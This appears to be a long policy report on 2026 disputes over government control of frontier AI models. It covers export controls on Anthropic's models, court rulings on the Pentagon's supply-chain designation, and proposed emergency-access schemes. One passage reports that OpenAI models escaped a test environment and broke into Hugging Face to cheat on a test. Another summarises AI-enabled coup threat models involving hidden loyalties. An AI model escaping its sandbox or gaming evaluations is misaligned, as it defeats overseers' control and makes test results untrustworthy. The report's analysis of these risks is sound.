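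Anthropic made concessions to get the models back. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It promised US agencies earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them.

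### Whether answering a prompt counts as an export

The June letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

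Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and also releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which they treat as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

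The government's best answer is distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation seems a weak basis for controlling a chat. The government has a much stronger case over Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the model's weights.

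The order's breadth is also hard to justify. The military intelligence rule covers only particular countries, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person.

In a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedures that the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global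 (2026).

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and that Fable 5 and its answers count as "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from government controls. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to block. Whether access is an export seems to remain unresolved, and the department could use the same power again.

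### A hospital abroad during the 18 days

Suppose that intruders broke into a French hospital group's network on the evening of 12 June (case B), and its technicians were using Fable 5 to read system logs and work out how the attackers got in. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 11:21 pm Paris time. If Anthropic took the full 90 minutes, the technicians would have lost the model shortly before 1 am on Saturday, while they were trying to stop the attack from spreading.

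They could have switched to another model. Fable 5 was three days old, so the hospital had probably not built its procedures around it, and the model's safeguards already blocked many requests that defenders make. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's models were still running. Switching might have taken some time and made reading logs and drafting routine repairs a little slower.

Losing Mythos 5 could have done more harm. If the attackers had used a zero-day in the hospital's appointment software, the technicians would have needed to find a flaw that nobody had reported, which is what Mythos 5 does best. Until 12 June, a French security firm in Project Glasswing might have used Mythos 5 to do this for the hospital. After that, the firm would have had to use the older Mythos Preview, if Anthropic still offered it, or a weaker model. Repairs after a serious attack take days or weeks, so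 most or all of the work would have taken place during the ban.

The table shows which of the two new models a hospital could have used, directly or through a security firm.

| Dates | Hospital in the United States | Hospital in France |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 through a Glasswing partner | The same |
| 12 to 26 June | Neither | Neither |
| 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5 through an approved US organisation | Neither |
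| From 1 July | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 through a Glasswing partner | The same, once Anthropic restored its foreign partners |

On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, American and foreign. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored.

In the four days from 26 June, a French engineer could use Mythos 5 if employed by an approved American company, but not if employed by a French hospital. The hospital could not apply for an exemption itself, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic. Nobody had published criteria or a timetable for granting exemptions.

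An approved American company could still have helped. If the appointment software was a common commercial product, the company could have used Mythos 5 to find the flaw, and the software's maker could have sent a fix to every customer. Helping would have been harder if the software was written only for French hospitals. The hospital could have sent its code and logs to the American company and asked for a report, which is a form of tasked use. But the Commerce Department had just treated a model's answers to foreigners as exports, so a cautious lawyer might have advised the company to refuse.

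The cut-off would probably have delayed the hardest part of this hospital's repair by some days, but most of its emergency work could have continued. A longer ban, or one that covered every American model, would be far more serious.

### How the government has applied the order

The voluntary review began to affect releases before officials had finished designing it. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On 8 July the administration cleared a wide release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

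The think tank argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just shut down a competitor's models. OpenAI did choose to agree, and the delay was short. But no developer is publicly known to have refused such a request, so it is unclear what would happen to one that did. Cooperating also doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid restrictions. Anthropic let the US government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the Commerce Department still blocked the model three days after its release.

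The government's general worry about these models seemed more justified in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Spencer Fane calls this different in kind from the Fable jailbreak because nobody had told the models to attack anything. An early review might catch such behaviour, but an export ban on foreign customers would not have prevented it.

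The review framework was due on 1 August. That month an official said the administration had completed it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House did not publish it. Developers learned that the framework would not cover models with downloadable weights. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models on the commercial market, but he didn't say whether any developer had shown the agency an unreleased one.

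The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release. The institute could lose that role if developers are allowed to show new models only to the US government during the 30 days.

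Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary system with law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could generally release a model only after following the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Unlike the June letter, the bill would let a developer know in advance how long it might have to wait.

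The government may also need more capacity to judge models. *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report in El Comercio, says that CAISI, which has since changed its name, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Equal terms across borders

Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for approved American infrastructure operators before foreign users. To keep treating both groups alike after 26 June, it would have had to withhold the model from the Americans until the government let foreigners back in, and few people would want a company to leave a power grid less protected for the sake of equality. A developer can therefore honestly promise equal terms only as far as its home government allows.

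The next similar order may affect foreigners more. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, apparently to comply with the order. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, it can cut them off and keep serving Americans. American hospitals would then keep their access, but the government would face much less domestic pressure to reverse the order quickly.

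Microsoft's pledge to go to court over any order to suspend its European cloud operations would have been little use in June. The company made the pledge in its European Digital Commitments, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. It does not seem to have applied in June, because the letter went to Anthropic and Microsoft's own operations continued, although Fable 5 disappeared from its cloud as it did everywhere else. Even a successful lawsuit might not have produced a ruling within 18 days. The pledge is more useful against a long suspension, and as a sign to Washington that such an order would meet resistance.

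Allied governments had no quick remedy either. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of the models had set back allies' cyber capabilities. Several leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June, and President Macron met Amodei separately. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the directive at the summit.

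The episode strengthened the case for relying less on American developers. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, with plans for open-source AI and more computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Neither could have replaced Mythos 5 that summer, and even if these efforts succeed, the resulting models may still be less capable than the best American ones.

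Models with downloadable weights are a quicker alternative, and many of the best are Chinese. Singapore has already built its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would avoid driving customers and allies towards Chinese AI. An ally that ran its own copy of a Chinese model would be protected from another letter like Lutnick's. But it would have to check the model for hidden weaknesses before trusting it with a hospital's network, and it would still lack the strongest tools for finding zero-days.

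## Court rulings on a developer's usage limits, March to December 2026

Two federal courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. On 27 August 2026, a district judge in San Francisco struck down one supply-chain risk designation, and on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law. The appeals court's interpretation allows a developer to be treated as a national security risk for training its model to refuse certain tasks, however good its reasons.

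### Two designations under two laws

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the exclusion on 27 February, writing that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed such an order. The formal determinations followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws.

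Congress passed one of these laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through a globalised computer industry. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. He must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

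The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) describes the other determination, which relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws define a supply-chain risk with a list of hostile-sounding acts, including sabotage, but the lists begin and end differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
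|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last act in the list | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the designation barred | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Result in court | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

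The section 3252 designation was fairly narrow. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under section 4713, the Pentagon told contractors not to use Anthropic's products in any Pentagon work and gave its own offices 180 days to remove them.

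### Why the California judge saw no adversary

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and in August she decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour without a trial.

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly during contract talks. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

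Government lawyers also argued that a company so hostile in the press might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that one of them said at a hearing that the worry was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the military expected. Lin found nothing to support the claim that open refusal would lead to secret sabotage. She wrote that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, so the theory would let the secretary treat any stubborn supplier as a potential adversary.

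The government's account also kept changing. On 17 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" the company would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

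The Pentagon's procedure also counted against it. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it instead. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that a contract was "very close". The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it.

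### Retaliation for speech

Under the First Amendment, officials may not punish a company for criticising them. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

Lin relied on the officials' own statements as evidence of motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, a day after Amodei had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Michael wrote in his risk assessment that the danger had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

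The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had kept quiet about its refusal. Lin replied that the limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance and raised no supply-chain concern. She also read a government brief as conceding that signing would not have spared Anthropic the measures. That reading fits poorly with Hegseth's ultimatum, which had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. The quotations from Hegseth and Michael are much better evidence of retaliation.

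Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not order anyone to buy Claude, and she wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

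Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" in its dictionary sense, to "arrange, operate, or control", a phrase Anthropic later quoted in its petition for rehearing. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it deliberately controls how Claude works, and section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person". The judges therefore called it a "certainty", not just a risk, that Anthropic would manipulate its product, as the conservative news site RedState reported in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

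Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same list showed that Congress meant only hostile acts. The majority answered that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that the law's application depends on what a supplier does to a product, not on its reasons for doing it.

The judges also had to decide whether the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". Claude's trained restrictions had already stopped some tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the fear was reasonable because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk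 Designation* quotes these passages.

This reasoning is stronger for future models than for the ones the Pentagon already had. Anthropic cannot change a delivered copy, and its two exclusions, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, were only in contracts. The Pentagon can test each new version, but no test covers every situation a missile crew might face, and a commander who has seen the model refuse other requests has some reason to doubt it. The reasoning is weaker because the same doubt applies to every developer's model.

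The majority gave the Pentagon considerable latitude on the remaining points. National Law Review reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, since the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion after the exclusion. It also held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

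### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, thought the majority had misread the law. Her main argument was that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in a list. When general words follow specific ones, judges often limit the general words to things of the same kind.

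She added that the majority's reading leaves the statute's references to hostile and deceptive conduct with no real effect. For example, a supplier that maliciously adds a hidden function to a radar program has also "controlled" how the program works, so if control alone is enough, Congress had no need to mention malice.

Henderson also relied on the law's purpose. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She argued that the majority's approach would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a contract limit the government dislikes, even a lawful limit applied in good faith. The contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being "designated a national security threat".

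Henderson's reading of the list seems more natural. The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted a broader law. But "any person" broadens who might do harm without settling what counts as harm. Even on Henderson's reading, "any person" would include a disloyal American engineer who sabotaged a system. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

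### How both rulings can stand

The appeals judges noted that the two courts had interpreted different statutes. Section 3252 requires a hostile motive, and the judges accepted that Lin had reasonably found none. They held that section 4713 does not require such a motive.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, because both courts considered the same quarrel. The appeals judges found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. They pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published calls for limits on AI. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continuing talks, because officials who were close to a deal could hardly have believed that Anthropic was a saboteur. She was also judging more measures, including Trump's ban across all agencies and Hegseth's attempted boycott, which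 are much harder to explain as a dispute over one contract.

In practice, the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies may use Claude and contractors may use it for other customers. After a hurricane (case A), FEMA could use Claude to sort calls for help, but a company running the Army's damage map under a Pentagon contract could not use Claude for that map.

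### What contractors must now do

The ban reaches companies through their contracts, mainly through clause 52.204-30 of the federal purchasing rules, which forbids contractors to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The September ruling did not itself order any contractor to stop using Claude, but National Law Review expects the government to enforce the ban more actively now that it has won.

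The clause is clear for a contractor that uses Claude to analyse satellite images for the Air Force, but much less clear for one whose payroll software runs on Claude or whose engineers use a design tool that includes it. Contractors have also received letters, with varying wording, asking them to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. Some may find it simplest to remove Claude from the whole company, which would cause part of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

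Before Lin's first order in March, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already replaced Claude on a project for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries. The company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. However, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describes a surge in public use of Claude alongside the contractors' caution. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence firms would have had no such public demand to offset its losses.

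### The request for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court ("en banc"). According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's notice and response protections, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

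The due process argument may be the most promising. In August the same court ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company", because the government had not given it notice and a chance to respond before labelling it. Lin relied on that decision. An American supplier with a Top Secret clearance presumably has at least as strong a right to be heard as Hesai.

The government filed its opposition on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with a reading of "manipulate" that could apply to most software suppliers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small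 sample. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December, and the September decision stands in the meantime.

Congress could also change the law. In July a courtroom report, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), said that next year's defence bill would prohibit designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. If the final bill amends only section 3252, the Pentagon could still use section 4713.

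### Which developers' limits could count as a risk

Almost every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, which counts as manipulating the product on the D.C. Circuit's reading. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon arguably fits that definition better than Anthropic's did, because OpenAI can update its filters while the military is using the model. National Law Review extends the point to ordinary business software, where a supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government its product, and one that can send updates could manipulate the product.

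The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, so most suppliers are in no immediate danger. But both findings depend heavily on his judgement, and the appeals judges were reluctant to second-guess him. Whether a developer's limits count as a security risk may therefore depend largely on whether the Pentagon objects to them.

This affects the three kinds of neutrality commitment differently. A developer that promised to stay out of warfare, and trained its model to refuse targeting work, would be doing exactly what the majority described. A promise not to take sides could cause trouble in a war abroad (case D) if the developer planned to withdraw service from both armies and one was American, because the Pentagon could call that a plan to deny it a critical product. A promise of equal terms for users everywhere seems safest, because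 offering the same model to a Brazilian ministry does not change how it works for the US Army.

Anthropic lost even though its two exclusions existed only in its contract. Such limits should do better in court than limits trained into the model, because they don't change the product's design or operation, and a commander facing a missile attack (case C) knows that the software will respond. But the majority treated the contract terms as evidence of what Anthropic might later train into Claude. To benefit from the distinction, a developer would probably have to promise not to enforce its contract limits through training, and let the Pentagon test each new version for refusals.

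The drawback of that promise is that a contract limit without technical backing depends on the customer's honesty. The ruling gives developers a reason to choose this kind of limit, even though it is the easiest to break. It also gives them a reason to disclose less about their restrictions, although a commander is safer knowing about a refusal in advance.

### The government's right to choose its suppliers

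The government responds to these worries by arguing that nobody has a right to sell to the Pentagon. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael welcomed the September ruling, saying that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

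Much of this is right. Anthropic never disputed the central point, that a military can buy a model without usage limits from a company willing to sell one, and had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

A designation also decides what other companies may use when they work for the Pentagon. The government said it needed this power because Claude could otherwise return through a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's assessment had not mentioned this concern and that the ordinary purchasing rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors. The appeals judges thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. That may be true, but an ordinary termination would not have required a contractor to check whether its design software contained Claude.

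Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A developer can still refuse, and a designation, unlike an order under the Defense Production Act, does not force it to supply anything. But the developer has to be ready to lose its contractors' defence work as well as its own.

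## Proposed arrangements for joint and tasked use

In the disputes of 2026, governments and developers argued over terms when the models were already in use. Space agencies and supercomputing centres have had milder versions of the same problem and found ways to share equipment in a crisis. Their experience is a useful guide to the arrangements now proposed for AI.

### How countries share satellites

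Under the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters, space agencies photograph disaster areas for one another and for countries that have no satellites. The European, French and Canadian space agencies set it up in 2000. It now has 17 members, including agencies of the United States, China, Russia and India, and draws on more than 270 satellites. In November 2025 the United Nations made the 1,000th request, after an earthquake in Afghanistan, according to the charter's article *1,000 activations for the International Charter*.

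Only listed organisations, mostly national disaster agencies, can activate the charter. At first nearly all of them came from member countries, but since 2012 the members have let other countries' agencies apply to be listed. The Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025) counts 98 listed users from 87 countries. A user can also request activation on behalf of another country, and UN bodies and an Asian network can do so for the countries they serve.

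According to the charter's *Charter Activation Process*, an operator on duty around the clock then checks who is asking. An on-call officer picks the most suitable satellites and drafts a plan, but each member tasks its own satellites, and only if it can meet the request. Specialists turn the images into maps. The case usually closes within several weeks.

Members of the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters cooperate voluntarily and exchange no funds, according to its *Text of the Charter* (2000). Users must use the information only for purposes agreed with the secretariat, report afterwards on how they used it, and confirm that nobody will sue if something goes wrong. Members must give 180 days' notice before leaving.

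The charter does not cover acts of war or refugee crises, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. But its 2000 text counts defence and security bodies among the services that may ask for help, so the exclusion depends on the event, not the user. An AI developer that copied this rule could let an army use its model after a hurricane (case A) and still keep out of wars.

Some events are hard to classify because an explosion or a broken dam can be an accident or an attack, and somebody has to decide which while people are waiting for help. In 2023 the members responded to an explosion in Guinea and a missing Chinese fishing vessel, but they rejected a request about a flood from a broken dam in Russia as outside the charter's scope.

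The narrow scope seems to have helped the members stay together. In 2023, the second year of the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia's space agency helped the French, German and European agencies write that year's report. That August, the members covered a storm in Russia. In 2024 they handled 85 activations in 52 countries, a record at the time, according to the *24th Annual Report of the Charter*. The UN's satellite centre, which can activate the charter, also maps war zones outside the charter as part of its own work, according to the charter's *Global Reach*.

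### What AI developers could copy

The charter is tasked use with many owners. In an AI version, a listed disaster agency would call a shared desk, and an on-call officer would divide up the work. One company's model might sort calls for help while another's compared aerial photographs. Private companies could take part, as Planet, Maxar and ICEYE already do in the charter by contributing satellite data.

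Most of the procedure would carry over to AI models. The desk would check its users in advance, so disaster agency staff would not have to prove who they worked for during an emergency. Users would state their purpose and report afterwards, which would give developers some of the information they lack when a contractor supplies the model. The promise not to sue fits less well because a model, unlike a satellite photograph, can wrongly show a flooded road as open and send an ambulance into the water. Victims of a careless error should probably have some remedy.

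Developers could manage the extra load from ordinary questions. Suppose a country normally accounts for 0.2% of a developer's traffic, and a cyclone multiplies all its messages by 17. OpenAI saw a rise that large in Sri Lanka, but only in messages about the storm. The extra load would be 3.2% of the developer's usual traffic, which a large company could probably absorb free of charge. After a cyberattack (case B), thousands of AI agents might work for days on hospital networks, and a developer would want someone to pay for that. It would also have to worry about misuse, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help a hacker much more than a flood map would.

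A company has no democratic mandate to decide which disasters deserve its attention. The satellite charter largely avoids this problem. A public authority asks for help, the event qualifies if it meets a definition agreed beforehand, and the operator decides only whether its satellites can help. Developers that joined a similar scheme would give up much of their discretion over individual emergencies, although they would still influence the definition.

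Nobody appears to have proposed such a charter for frontier AI. The satellite charter's anniversary article discusses how automated damage assessment could speed up the charter's mapping, but that would bring AI into the satellite scheme without giving disaster agencies any right to use a frontier model.

### Supercomputers in the pandemic

In March 2020, US agencies, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers time on powerful computers. By October 2021 it had 43 members from many countries. It had reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, on subjects from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a US government plan for a successor.

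The consortium was working within a week because it used the National Science Foundation's existing system for reviewing proposals. But this haste left it without formal agreements between its members, so it could support only open, publishable research, which ruled out much work on patient care, cybersecurity and defence. It also meant a lot of extra work for staff and delays to other scientific projects. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020) called the consortium an ad hoc effort that was hard to set up and run, and warned that any delay can be critical in a pandemic.

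Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve* reported that the consortium's leaders then called for a permanent reserve. The government's blueprint compares it to the merchant ships and civilian aircraft that the US military can call on in a crisis. Computer owners would sign agreements beforehand. A programme office would write rules for activating and shutting off the reserve, and a separate federal body would approve each activation. Everyone would rehearse at least once a year.

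The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year. The larger expense is spare capacity, which the blueprint puts at 20% on top of what an agency already buys. Owners could use the extra machines for their own work between emergencies. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer maker that commented on the plan, thought owners should not be able to withhold promised capacity once it was needed. Satellite operators, by contrast, promise only their best efforts.

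It is unclear whether the reserve ever got beyond planning. Parashar (2022), who co-wrote the blueprint, was still presenting it as a vision the following July. The blueprint's most useful idea for AI is spare capacity, because a developer with machines in reserve could serve a disaster agency at once without making its other customers wait. Spare capacity would still leave open which model runs on those machines and what that model may do.

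### Strategic compute and emergencies that do not end

OpenAI has come closest to applying the idea of a reserve to AI. In May 2026 Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, asked congressional leaders for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff for running frontier models. He argued that models improve within months, while new data centres take much longer to build. He pointed to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run an OpenAI model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

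Lehane compares this supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil the US government stores in case supplies are disrupted. But his letter describes something closer to an ordinary military asset, "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". It proposes no emergency trigger, no limits on use and no end date. OpenAI would gain from the plan, since it sells models for the government to run on such machines.

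A permanent supply has good uses, such as defending networks against weekly attacks, but it also makes it easier for emergency powers to outlast the emergency. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the worst outcome, a coup. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems that did the same work could remove this obstacle. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

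A real emergency could create two of these dangers even if no one planned a coup. A president might obtain a model that no longer refuses certain orders, use it to manage troops and police after an attack, and then find reasons to keep it. By the time anyone objected, the government might no longer need many of the officials who could have refused an order.

Davidson and colleagues think a company's leaders might also try to seize power, so leaving every model with its developer would not remove the risk. They want developers to train models not to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest capabilities. Emergency access could follow the same principles. It would lapse unless the legislature renewed it, much as Britain's emergency regulations do, and legislators could read the records. The model would still refuse to help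 anyone seize power, even if the developer waived its other limits.

The computing reserve's separate overseer would be a weaker safeguard because, as another federal body, it might answer to the same president who wanted the access. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts with security clearances whom the government could call up in a crisis. This corps would offer some protection that a computing reserve doesn't, because experts from outside government can refuse an improper request and warn others about it.

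### Doing the task or handing over the model

Whether the developer can enforce an end date depends on who holds the model. In tasked use, the developer keeps the model and can stop accepting jobs. If the state has a copy, the developer has to trust the state to delete it, or at least to stop using it.

A copy is faster during the emergency but takes longer to prepare. Once the state has tested and installed it, the state can use it without contacting the developer, even if an attacker cuts the internet connection. However, the copy may be a version or two out of date. Tasked use gives the state the developer's newest model, and an automated service can return an answer in seconds, which is quick enough for a damage map. But a crew trying to stop a missile (case C) should not depend on a distant data centre that the same enemy may be attacking.

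Tasked use exposes more of the state's secrets. A hospital's system logs may include details about patients, and a navy that asks about one strait every night reveals where it expects trouble. Developers can assign staff with security clearances to such work, but some governments will not show a foreign company their military intelligence on any terms. If the state takes a copy of the model instead, it keeps its secrets, but a spy might steal the developer's weights, or the state's own engineers might retrain the model to remove its refusals.

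If the developer does the work itself, it knows more about how the state uses the model, though a task does not always reveal its purpose. A list of ships near a coast can help a rescue service find a missing ferry or help an air force choose targets. The satellite charter's rules on stated purposes and later reports would help here. A user could lie, but the lie would be on record, and the developer could refuse that user's next request.

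Developers may like responsibility for the results least about tasked use. A company that runs the task produces the answer, so if its model labels an ambulance as a military truck, it can hardly say that it only sold software. Its engineers might also lose their legal protection from attack if they prepared a task for a particular strike. If the developer hands over a copy of the model instead, the state makes most decisions about its use, although the developer would still have to answer for defects that it knew about and did not disclose. A contract could make the developer responsible for careless work and the state responsible for acting on the result, but outsiders would need some record of the task to tell which was at fault.

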